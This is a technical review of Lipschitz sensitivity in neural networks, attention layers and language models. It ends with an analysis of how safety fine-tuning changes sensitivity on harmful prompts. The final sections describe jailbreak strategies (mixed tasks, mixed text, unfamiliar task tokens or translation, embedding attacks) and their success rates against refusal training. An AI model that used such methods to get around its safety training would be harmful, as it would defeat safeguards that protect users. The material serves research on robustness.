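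One of their methods feeds the individual networks' outputs into another network, whose Lipschitz constant must be below a set limit. For three networks with equal constants, the limit is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The added network can meet this limit by scaling the outputs down, which gives no protection. Averaging the networks' outputs can also reduce the margin wherever the networks disagree.

A low constant may even be a sign that a network has learned nothing. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, describe a network trained on random labels of −1 and 1. If it cannot memorise them, the best it can do is output 0 for every input, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, sensitivity rose as they shuffled more of the labels, then fell once the network could no longer fit the noise.

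### Training and width

Khromov and Singh also tracked how sensitivity changes during ordinary training. Their lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm at any training input, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. On a simplified, one-dimensional version of MNIST, the lower estimate grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold in a network with 256 units per hidden layer. With 65,536 units per layer, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold.

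This growth does not show that training makes a network easier to fool. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the logits of correct classes pull further ahead, so the margin can grow along with the sensitivity. This cannot fully explain the growth, because the constants also grew with a squared-error loss, which does not reward ever larger logits. Their main results do not include accuracy under attack, so they don't show how the ratio of margin to sensitivity changed.

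For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower estimate. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower estimate is much closer to the true value for realistic inputs. In a classification problem with only two input variables, the lower estimate was 136, while a search over a million points found 144 and the upper bound was 389. The steepest points lay near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, measuring the gradient at adversarially altered images raised the lower estimate only slightly. These checks support their argument, but they cannot rule out narrow steep regions in high-dimensional inputs.

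Sensitivity can rise and then fall as a network grows. When Khromov and Singh widened convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, the lower estimate and the upper bound both peaked when the network was just large enough to fit its training data. The loss on test images followed a similar curve. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found the same peak in other convolutional networks.

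Abuduweili and Liu conclude more generally that wider networks are more robust. They derive a formula for the constant of a network with random weights, in which the width d of the hidden layers appears as

√(d / ((d + n)(d + m)))

for n inputs and m outputs. This expression falls with width only when d is above √(nm), which is about 89 for MNIST. A lower constant also does not imply greater robustness here. Their networks start with biases of zero, and the logits of such a ReLU network equal its Jacobian multiplied by the input. If extra width shrinks the whole Jacobian, the logits and the margin shrink with it.

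### Must a less sensitive classifier be less accurate?

Most of the robust networks above lost accuracy on unaltered images. Some researchers had argued that this trade-off is inevitable, for example because images of different classes may lie very close together. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. The table gives the smallest distance in each case, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images from the real-label results.

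| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With real labels, the classes are at least three times as far apart as the attack limit. Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

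fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest value. At an image of class y, f for that class is 0, and f for every other class is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so class y still has the smallest value. Each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so the classifier is smooth as well as accurate.

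The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that a network can learn it from examples. The function requires distances to every possible image of a class, including those outside the training set. Separation alone implies little about whether a network can learn to classify new images. With random labels, CIFAR-10 images remain 0.125 apart, more than twice the attack limit, so a smooth function fits these labels too, but no classifier could use that function to predict the random labels of new images.

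Current methods fall short in learning a robust function, although a network can represent one. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images and reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Without that access, their adversarially trained network classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images.

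## How is sensitivity measured in a language model?

The smallest possible edit to a language model's input replaces, adds or removes one token. Gradients describe the effect of much smaller changes, so researchers compute them with respect to the tokens' embeddings or the vectors in a later layer.

### Gradients between words

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, represents each token as 768 numbers, so a 20-token prompt becomes a point with 15,360 coordinates. The gradient of a chosen output, such as the log probability of the next token, has one slope for each coordinate.

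Almost none of the embedding space corresponds to text. At each position, only 50,257 points are the embeddings of tokens. The network can process the vector halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", but no user can type it. If a ball around a prompt contains no other prompt, its local Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity only to changes that no user can make by typing. A larger ball includes some real edits, but the network may still be most sensitive at a point between them. An upper bound on the constant holds for every edit inside the ball, though it may be far too high for all of them. The ball excludes edits that add or remove tokens, because they change the number of coordinates. Some training methods alter the embeddings directly, so they also cover points that don't correspond to any text.

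The estimated effect of swapping one token for another is the dot product of the gradient at that position and the difference between the two embeddings. A single backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. The estimates are accurate only if the output is nearly linear between the two embeddings.

Prompt length also affects measured sensitivity. If every token in a 100-token prompt moves by a distance of 1, the whole prompt moves by 10 in the ℓ2 norm. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) instead uses a norm based on the token that changes most, so prompt length does not matter. The choice of norm can therefore affect a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts if one group is longer.

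### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers use attention to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a score for that token and each earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head multiplies the tokens' vectors by a matrix and outputs their weighted average.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. To see why, suppose each token's vector is a single number, and the score of two tokens is the product of their numbers. A prompt has three tokens with the numbers s, −s and 0. The last token's score with every token is 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3, and the output at the last position is the average of the three numbers, which is 0.

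If the last number rises slightly, weight shifts from −s to s. When s is large, the weight shifts faster and also moves the average further. The slope of the output is 1/3 plus the variance of the three numbers:

1/3 + 2s²/3

This value is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no finite constant bounds it for every s. Kim and colleagues prove the result for all ℓp norms.

A local constant still exists because a ball around one prompt is bounded, and a function with a continuous gradient has a largest slope on any closed and bounded region. Kim and colleagues also designed a variant of attention with a finite global constant, which computes scores from the squared distance between two tokens' vectors instead of their dot product.

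The proof covers attention alone, but many language models first apply LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Emadi shows that the input to attention is then bounded however large the original vectors are, so the layer as a whole has a finite global constant. The resulting bound is too large to be useful. LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation, with a small number ε added to the variance to avoid division by zero. Its slope can be as large as 1/√ε, which is 316 for the common choice of ε = 10⁻⁵. For a model with 24 layers and two LayerNorms in each, Emadi's formula gives a bound of about 10¹²⁰, even if every other component has a constant of 1.

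### When a swap is too long for the gradient

In the same small example, the gradient can mislead about the effect of a token swap. Suppose s is 10 and we replace the last token, whose number is 0, with one with a different number.

| New number | Actual output | Estimate from the slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 67 |

The estimate is accurate for a step of 0.01 but almost seven times too high for a step of 1. The output is a weighted average, so it levels off at 10 once nearly all the weight is on the first token.

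The gradient can also greatly underestimate the effect of a swap. At an input of 1, the slope is only 0.009 because the attention weights have almost stopped changing. Based on that slope, a swap from 1 to −1 would change the output by about 0.02, but it actually changes the output from 10 to −10. This is gradient masking, and it can arise in an ordinary attention head without being designed.

In a trained model, the range over which the gradient's linear estimate holds can differ for every attention head and prompt. A gradient norm alone therefore does not show how much a real edit will change the output, but we can measure that change by running the model on the edited prompt.

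### How fast the weights can shift

The softmax function limits how much attention weights can change when the attention scores change. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax's global Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2 for every ℓp norm. Many papers had used 1, and one had claimed 1/4.

The value of 1/2 is consistent with the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4, which applies to one probability as a function of the difference between two scores. Suppose one score rises by a small amount t and the other falls by t, so the pair of scores moves a distance of √2 · t. Their difference changes by 2t, so each probability changes by at most t/2. The pair of probabilities therefore moves by at most √2 · t/2, half the distance the scores moved.

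Real models come close to this limit. Nair gave two language models 100 prompts from a set of questions about everyday physical tasks and made small random changes to the models' attention scores. The largest ratio of change in attention weights to change in scores was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. These are maxima, so they do not describe a typical head.

Emadi measures the scores and the weights with different norms. Every score may change by up to ε, and the result is the total change in the weights, added up over all tokens. For small ε, the largest possible total is θε, where

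θ = 4 · max p(S)(1 − p(S))

Here S is any group of tokens and p(S) is the group's combined weight. The factor θ is 1 if some group holds exactly half the weight, and close to 0 only if a single token holds nearly all of it. With 90% of the weight on one token, θ is 0.36, and with 99% it is 0.04.

The two measures can give very different values. If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens, the slope of softmax in the ℓ2 norm is only 0.001, but θ is 1. An attacker who can raise half the scores by ε and lower the rest by ε moves as much weight as possible, while one limited to a change of fixed ℓ2 size would have to spread it over 1,000 scores and could move very little.

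Emadi also tracked attention early in the training of three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters. Attention became much more concentrated, with the largest weight in each attention row rising on average from 0.010 to 0.174. The median of a lower bound on θ still stayed close to 1 in every sampled layer. This is expected, because θ is at least 1 minus the square of the largest weight, which is 0.97 for a weight of 0.174. Concentration lowers this kind of sensitivity only when one token holds most of the weight, which happened in a minority of rows.

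### A bound for one attention head

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, combine the softmax slope with the other parts of an attention head. They prove that the ℓ2 norm of the head's Jacobian at a given input is at most

‖Wⱽ‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · max ‖M(pᵢ)‖)

Each factor is the largest amount by which a matrix can stretch a vector:

- Wⱽ is the matrix that transforms the tokens' vectors before the head averages them.
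- P contains the attention weights, with one row per token. Its norm is 1 if every token spreads its weight evenly over all N tokens, and √N if they all put their full weight on the same one. This term covers changes to the vectors while the weights stay fixed.
- X contains the tokens' vectors, and A combines the two matrices that compute the scores. Long vectors make the scores change faster and also move the average further, so the norm of X enters squared. The factor 2 arises because a token's vector affects its own row of scores and also the scores that other tokens have with it.
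- M(pᵢ) is the Jacobian of softmax for row i. Its norm is near 0 if one token holds nearly all the weight, 1/N if the weight is even, and 1/2 if two tokens share it equally. The bound uses the row with the largest norm.

For the example with the numbers 10, −10 and 0, Wⱽ and A are both 1, ‖P‖ is 1.1, ‖X‖² is 200 and the largest softmax norm is 1/3. The bound is 134, twice the true value of 67. Two earlier bounds that Yudin and colleagues compare with theirs do not use the attention weights and give about 625 and 4,800.

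The new bound was tighter on average than the earlier ones across all heads and layers of ViT-L, a large image transformer, when tested on 5,000 photographs of only 196 tokens each. Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, while one of the earlier bounds grows with its square root. For prompts of many thousands of tokens, that earlier bound could be tighter. The new bound's advantage comes from small softmax norms, and a single row with its weight split between two tokens is enough to remove it. Nair's measurements show that such rows, or rows in which one token holds about half the weight, occur in language models.

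The formula's value also applies only at the input where it is computed. If the last number in the example is 1 instead of 0, the bound falls to 1.5, but moving that number from 1 to −1 changes the output by 20 over a distance of 2, a ratio of 10. A bound on the local Lipschitz constant therefore has to use the largest value of the formula anywhere in the ball.

### Training for insensitive attention

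Luo and colleagues describe limiting the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem. One attempt is JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), a training penalty that Yudin and colleagues derive from their bound. Computing the exact softmax norm for every row would take too long, so they use an upper bound that needs only the two largest weights in the row, p₁ and p₂:

g = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

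For the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate g is 0.40 and the exact norm is 0.39. On ViT-L, the average error of g was 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. The penalty adds up the logarithm of the largest row value of g in each head, over all heads and layers. It favours attention that is either nearly even or almost entirely on one token. A second version divides g by a similar quantity for the k-th largest weight, and this favours an even spread over at least k tokens.

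Yudin and colleagues trained ViT-B, a smaller image transformer, with both versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 91.1 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, first version | 88.8 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, second version, k = 10 | 91.1 | 30.3 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
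| Imagenette, no penalty | 98.0 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Imagenette, second version, k = 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the penalty considerably reduced the whole network's Jacobian norm at the test images, but the networks remained easy to fool. The first version raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points under PGD but by only 1.5 under AutoAttack. PGD took only four steps, so it was a weak test. Gradient masking may also explain some of the gap, because the penalty rewards the saturated attention that hid a large change in the example above. Yudin and colleagues note that gradients through the scores vanish when attention is almost entirely on one token. The gradient penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used had a far larger effect at the same attack size, though on a different network and dataset.

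JaSMin's effect on language models is unknown because all these tests used images. The second version would also need changes before it could be used on most language models. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first k − 1 rows have fewer than k weights and the penalty becomes infinite.

### Prompts with the same meaning

Users rarely care about a tiny move in embedding space, but they do notice when a harmless rewording changes the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain such changes with gradients. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that a given layer of the model computes for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π be the probability of a chosen next token, usually the letter of the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in log probability:

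log π(h₁) − log π(h₀) ≈ (gradient at h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the gradient norm times the distance between h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu treat this product as an upper bound on the change. Unlike the gradient norm alone, the product does not depend on the units of h.

Liu and Chu multiplied the distance between two versions of a prompt by the gradient in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but more slowly, so the product rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers bring images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent prompts apart.

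Liu and Chu's comparison of the image classifier with the language models is uneven because they scaled every vector in the classifier to length 1 before measuring distances, but used the raw vectors for the language models. Vectors in a transformer often get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distances between them even if their directions stayed the same.

The product can be far larger than the actual change. The two are equal only if the difference between the prompts points along the gradient and the output is linear. Llama 3.2 3B uses vectors with 3,072 coordinates, so a difference in a random direction would typically change the output by 1/55 of the product. Liu and Chu plot the product and the observed changes separately but do not report their ratio.

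The product can also be too small, because it ignores the curvature of the function. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average change in log probability between two templates was 2.49, which is a factor of 12 in probability. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the difference between their logits is exactly linear in h. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 50% and its log probability falls by 2.49, the first-order estimate is only 1.57. If it starts at 99%, the estimate is 0.07. Log probability is nearly flat where the model is confident and gets steeper as confidence falls, so the estimate of a drop is always too low.

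Another gap appears in an experiment where Liu and Chu replaced h₀ with h₁ at a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers as usual. This made the distance at that layer 0, and so the product was 0 too. But on Qwen1.5-4B, the two prompts' log probabilities still differed by an average of 1.66 when the replacement was a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 when it was halfway and 0.73 when it was three quarters of the way. The vector h therefore cannot contain everything that later layers use. It probably leaves out the vectors at other token positions, which later attention heads also use. Copying one prompt's vector into the other's computation would bring the outputs closer under almost any explanation, so the reduction from 2.49 does not prove that the distance causes prompt sensitivity, although Liu and Chu conclude that it does.

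### How well does the product track observed sensitivity?

Liu and Chu tested the product against behaviour using PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, the score is the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a correct answer and the other does not. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. If nine templates lead to a correct answer, 9 × 3 = 27 pairs differ in correctness and the score is 27/66, or about 0.41. The final score is the average over all questions.

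Within each family, models with a higher average product also had higher scores. This is weak evidence because each family had only two or three models, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. Models in a family also differ in size, so anything else that changes with size would show a similar pattern.

The templates explain part of the observed changes. Some end with the word "Answer:", and others end right after the last option. A letter is a much more natural next token after the first kind, even for a model that handles both equally well. Liu and Chu found that in every model except two small GPT-2 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did.

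They also compared how different edits affected the distance between prompts. Typing errors usually had the largest effect, followed by changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, then paraphrases of a few words. The results for template edits are less clear. The main text says that misaligned tokens moved the vectors more than synonyms did, but the appendix says the opposite for every model.

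### Comparing answers instead of slopes

Behavioural measures avoid these difficulties by running the model on several versions of a prompt and comparing the outputs. PromptSensiScore compares only whether the answers are correct, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score of 0. POSIX, an index that Chatterjee and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the model's response to one version of a prompt and measures how much the log probability of that response changes under another version. It can therefore detect a shift too small to change the answer.

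Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examine which combinations of words the output depends on. They hide some of the words in a question and record the log odds of the correct answer. The interaction of "green" and "hand", for example, is

v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

where v is the log odds with only those words visible. It captures the effect of the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, beyond the effects of the two words alone. Larger groups of words have similar formulas with more terms.

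Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity compares the strong interactions under two templates. For each interaction, it divides the difference between the two values by the average of their magnitudes. The result is 0 for an interaction that stays the same, 0.67 for one that doubles and 2 for one that changes sign. In one example, writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers" in the template changed a model's answer from right to wrong. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

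In their case studies, Qin and colleagues found that 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size even when the answer stayed the same, which they see as hidden instability. Some of this instability may come from the arithmetic, since an interaction between four words combines 16 outputs, and small shifts in each can add up. This could also help explain why they found interactions between many words to be the least stable.

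Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models and in those with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Models that use all their parameters for every token were generally less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered sensitivity.

Unlike a local Lipschitz constant, all three behavioural measures average over the versions the researchers chose, so a model can have a low score even if one wording changes its answer completely.

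The choice of measure also depends on access to the model. Developers of closed models let outsiders send prompts but do not release the weights, and only some return probabilities.

| Measure | What it requires | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the embeddings | weights | no |
| Yudin and colleagues' bound | weights and attention weights for the prompt | no |
| Liu and Chu's product | gradients and internal vectors | no |
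| POSIX | probability of a given response under a different prompt | only if the developer allows users to score their own text |
| Qin and colleagues' metric | probability of the correct answer for every combination of hidden words | only if the developer returns that probability |
| PromptSensiScore | answers as text | yes |

Qin and colleagues' metric also takes many queries. A question with nine words and four one-word options has 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of hidden and visible words for each template.

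## Why does safety fine-tuning make a model less sensitive on harmful prompts?

Safety fine-tuning further trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, measured how it changes the gradient norm in a small transformer. The norm fell on harmful prompts and rose on harmless ones. They attribute the fall to the refusals being nearly identical. If a model gives every harmful prompt the same answer, its output doesn't need to depend on the prompt's details. They also infer that lower sensitivity makes attacks harder, but their results clearly support this for only one of the three types of attack they compared.

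### An artificial language

"Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. The harm comes from the combination of task and object. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language with this property so they could generate any number of prompts and know exactly why each was safe or unsafe.

A prompt in this language contains two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens, which represent the object. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the text tokens. It starts with a single symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with short sequences of others, using randomly chosen rules, until only text tokens remain. Each task token stands for a one-to-one substitution. To answer a safe prompt correctly, the model applies both substitutions to every text token. If one task turns A into B and the other then turns B into C, the answer for A is C.

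The text in each prompt comes from one of the grammar's two halves. Of the ten task tokens in the safety fine-tuning data, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and six are safe with text from one half and unsafe with text from the other. A prompt is safe if both of its tasks are safe for its text, and unsafe if both are unsafe. For most tasks, the model therefore has to consider the task and the text together.

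The correct answer to an unsafe prompt is a null token repeated for the length of the answer. The token stands for the stock phrases chat models use to refuse, such as "I can't explain".

The model is a GPT-style transformer with six layers and about 3 million parameters. It learned the grammar and the substitutions in 100,000 training steps, after which it answered safe and unsafe prompts alike. Safety fine-tuning then took another 10,000 steps.

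### Three ways to teach refusal

Jain and colleagues compared three training methods. All three use a preferred answer, and two also use a rejected one. For unsafe prompts, the preferred answer is the null token and the rejected answer is the result of the substitutions. For safe prompts, the two are swapped.

- Supervised fine-tuning minimises the usual prediction loss on the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one.
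- Unlearning minimises the loss on the preferred answer minus γ times the loss on the rejected answer, so it also makes the rejected answer less likely. The weight γ was 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the learning rate.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model with a copy from before safety fine-tuning. Let the gain of an answer be the increase in its log probability relative to that copy. DPO maximises log σ(β · gain of the preferred answer − γ · gain of the rejected answer), where σ is the sigmoid function.

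All three methods taught the model to refuse. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the models were at least 99.6% accurate at giving null tokens for unsafe prompts and at least 98.6% accurate at following the instructions in safe ones.

### What the gradient shows

The sensitivity measure uses the last text token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Jain and colleagues take the largest logit at that position and compute the ℓ2 norm of its gradient with respect to the input:

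‖∇ₓ maxⱼ hⱼ(x)‖₂

Here hⱼ(x) is the logit of token j. Their printed formula has argmax in place of max, which would give the token's index, but their text makes clear that they mean its logit. They call the result "local Lipschitzness", although it is the gradient norm at a single point.

After safety fine-tuning, histograms of this norm over the test prompts shifted lower for unsafe prompts, especially with DPO and unlearning, and higher for safe ones.

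On unsafe prompts, the norms before and after safety fine-tuning are computed for different logits. Before fine-tuning, the model follows the instruction, so an ordinary token has the largest logit. Afterwards, the null token does. The lower norm therefore shows that the null token's logit is now less sensitive than the ordinary token's logit was before, not that any particular logit became less sensitive. On safe prompts, the same token nearly always has the largest logit both times, so the comparison is more direct.

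### Why identical refusals might lower the gradient

On a safe prompt, the first token of the answer depends on the first text token and on both tasks. If any of these changes, a different token usually becomes correct, and its logit must rise above that of the previously correct token. On an unsafe prompt, the null token is correct whatever the first text token is. Jain and colleagues argue that lower sensitivity makes sense because the preferred answers to unsafe prompts vary much less. The network that Khromov and Singh described, which can do no better than output 0 for every input, is an extreme case of the same effect.

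However, identical answers do not guarantee a small gradient. Training determines the output at the prompts in the data, but the gradient also depends on the output between them. For example, the function sin(2πx) is 0 at every whole number, but its slope there is about 6.3. Training usually gives neural networks smoother functions than this, but identical refusals do not require it.

Refusals still depend on whether the prompt is unsafe. If both tasks change from unsafe to safe, the null token is no longer the correct output, so its lead over the other logits has to disappear somewhere between the two prompts. The model could be insensitive to the details of an unsafe prompt but still very sensitive to the features that make it unsafe.

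The differences between the training methods are harder to explain. All three methods trained the models to produce the same null token, and the models learned this almost equally well, yet sensitivity fell more with DPO and unlearning than with supervised fine-tuning. The refusals were identical under every method, so they cannot explain the difference. A possible reason is that DPO and unlearning also penalise the rejected answer. That answer depends on the text, so the penalty may suppress the computations that make the output vary with the text. Jain and colleagues do not test this.

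Their explanation also leaves open why sensitivity rose on safe prompts, where the correct answers did not change. Further training alone may raise it, since Khromov and Singh found that the Lipschitz constants of image classifiers grow during ordinary training. Alternatively, sensitivity may have risen because the model now has to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. For their analysis of the weights, Jain and colleagues gave a control model extra training in following instructions, with no null tokens. If that model's sensitivity on safe prompts rose just as much, further training would be the more likely cause.

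### What changes inside the model

Jain and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the vectors its layers compute. For each prompt, they took the distance from its activation to the average unsafe activation and subtracted the distance to the average safe one. The result is positive if the activation is closer to the safe average and negative if it is closer to the unsafe one. Safety fine-tuning separated the two groups, mostly in the deeper layers. The separation was larger with DPO and unlearning than with supervised fine-tuning.

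To find the cause, they subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning from the weights after it. They did this for the first fully connected layer in each of the last two transformer blocks. If W is the old weight matrix and ΔW the change, the new layer computes Wa + ΔWa for an incoming vector a. They report two properties of ΔW:

- Its output points mostly in directions that W could not produce. This is less surprising than it sounds, because W turns 192 numbers into 768 and can reach at most a quarter of the dimensions of its output space. A random direction would already have about 87% of its length outside W's reach. The comparison with the control model is better evidence, because its weight change pointed much less in such directions.
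- It acts mainly on unsafe prompts. Its effect on safe prompts was close to zero.

The abstract describes this as aligning unsafe inputs with the "null space" of the weights, but the measurements concern the null space of the transposed matrix, which contains the output directions that W cannot produce. Unsafe prompts therefore gain a new component and keep the old one. The abstract's wording could suggest instead that the weights cancel unsafe inputs. That would readily explain a lower sensitivity, because a layer that turns every unsafe input into zero passes on no differences between them.

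A made-up example with two numbers shows why this matters. Let s describe the content of a prompt, and let u be 1 for unsafe prompts and 0 for safe ones. Before safety fine-tuning, a layer outputs (s, 0). The weight change adds (0, 5u), which is a new direction and has no effect on safe prompts. Suppose the ordinary token's logit is s and the null token's logit is twice the layer's second output, or 10u. For an unsafe prompt with s = 3, the largest logit was 3, with a gradient norm of 1, and is now the null token's 10, with a gradient norm of 10. The weight change has both reported properties, and the model refuses every such prompt with the same logit, but the model's sensitivity has risen tenfold. Something in the later layers must therefore account for the fall that Jain and colleagues measured.

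They also found that after DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the total variance in activations among unsafe prompts, compared with 12% among safe ones. They conclude that safety fine-tuning leaves one dominant direction in the unsafe group and barely changes the shape of the safe group.

A direction's share of the variance can rise because the spread in other directions shrinks or because the spread in that direction grows, so a larger share does not necessarily mean that the unsafe activations have collapsed. Jain and colleagues describe the change both as a lower spread and as a greater spread in a single direction. If the change is mainly a greater spread in that direction, unsafe prompts differ from each other more than before, though in fewer ways. The effect on the output would depend on how strongly later layers respond to that direction.

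The gradient norms, the groups of activations, the weight change and the shares of variance were all measured, but the causal link between them is an inference. In the closest experiment to a test of that link, Jain and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from their values before safety fine-tuning to their values after it, and then up to 50% further in the same direction. Along this path, sensitivity fell on unsafe prompts and rose on safe ones, while the two groups of activations moved apart. These changes occurred together, but the experiment does not isolate the dominant direction or the identical refusals as the cause.

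### How to test the explanation

A better test would change only the refusals and keep the rest of the training the same. It would need to vary the refusals in two ways, once at random and once depending on the prompt. If the training data assigns one of 20 refusal tokens to each unsafe prompt at random, the best the model can do is give all 20 tokens equal probability on every unsafe prompt, which makes its output as constant as if it had been trained on a single null token.

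| Answer taught for unsafe prompts | Do the refusals vary? | Do they depend on the text? | Sensitivity if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the null token | no | no | low |
| One of 20 refusal tokens, chosen at random | yes | no | low |
| One of 20 refusal tokens, determined by the first text token | yes | yes | higher |

Researchers could also train another model to output the null token for an arbitrary group of harmless prompts. If sensitivity fell on those prompts too, the cause would be the constant answer rather than anything specific to harm. These experiments would take little work or compute, because Jain and colleagues have published their code and their small model originally took just over eight hours to train on one graphics card.

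Real refusals lie somewhere between the first and last rows of the table. Their wording is repetitive enough that *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) detects them by searching for ten fixed phrases, such as "i'm sorry" and "i cannot". But *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a safety fine-tuning dataset and found that most refusals were followed by a reason, which can depend on the request. A chat model might therefore be insensitive at the first token of a refusal and more sensitive a sentence later. The null-token model could not show this pattern, because its refusals never give reasons.

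### Sensitivity under attack

A jailbreak is a prompt written so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Jain and colleagues built three kinds in their artificial language:

- Mixed tasks combine a safe task token with an unsafe one, like a request for both the history of bombs and a bomb design.
- Mixed text draws on both halves of the grammar and uses tasks that are safe for one half and unsafe for the other, like a request to design a cycle and a bomb.
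- An unfamiliar task replaces one task token with another that stands for the same substitution but never appeared in safety fine-tuning. Their real-world counterpart is a harmful request translated into Kannada.

A fourth attack works directly on embeddings. It appends between one and ten vectors to the prompt and adjusts them with ten steps of gradient descent to make the model more likely to follow the instruction. The ℓ2 norm of the added vectors must stay below 1.

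Successful jailbreaks had gradient norms closer to those of safe prompts than ordinary unsafe prompts did. Stronger attacks came closer, although the histograms for jailbreaks and safe prompts did not fully overlap. Activations showed the same pattern, and the weight change from safety fine-tuning had little effect on jailbreak prompts. Jain and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work because the model processes them as if they were safe.

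The sensitivity result adds little to this conclusion, because it could be a consequence of the attack's success. When an attack succeeds, the model performs the substitutions, so its largest logit again belongs to an ordinary token whose correctness depends on the text. We would then expect a higher gradient norm whatever made the attack succeed. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so their results do not show whether failed attacks had lower norms, or whether the gradient norm of an unsafe prompt predicts how easily an attacker can modify it.

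### Does lower sensitivity make attacks harder?

Jain and colleagues infer that safety fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive on harmful prompts, and cite their attack results as confirmation. The table shows how accurately, in per cent, the models followed instructions they should have refused.

| Training | Learning rate | Unsafe prompts, no attack | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task |
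|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10⁻⁴ | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Supervised | 10⁻⁵ | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |

The results for mixed tasks fit the inference. At the higher learning rate, the mixed-task attack succeeded 31.5% of the time under DPO and 88.1% under supervised fine-tuning, and DPO had lowered sensitivity more. The difference nearly disappeared for the other two attacks. Mixed text, for example, succeeded 97.2% of the time under DPO and 100% under supervised fine-tuning, so an attacker who can choose between the attacks would succeed almost as often against either model.

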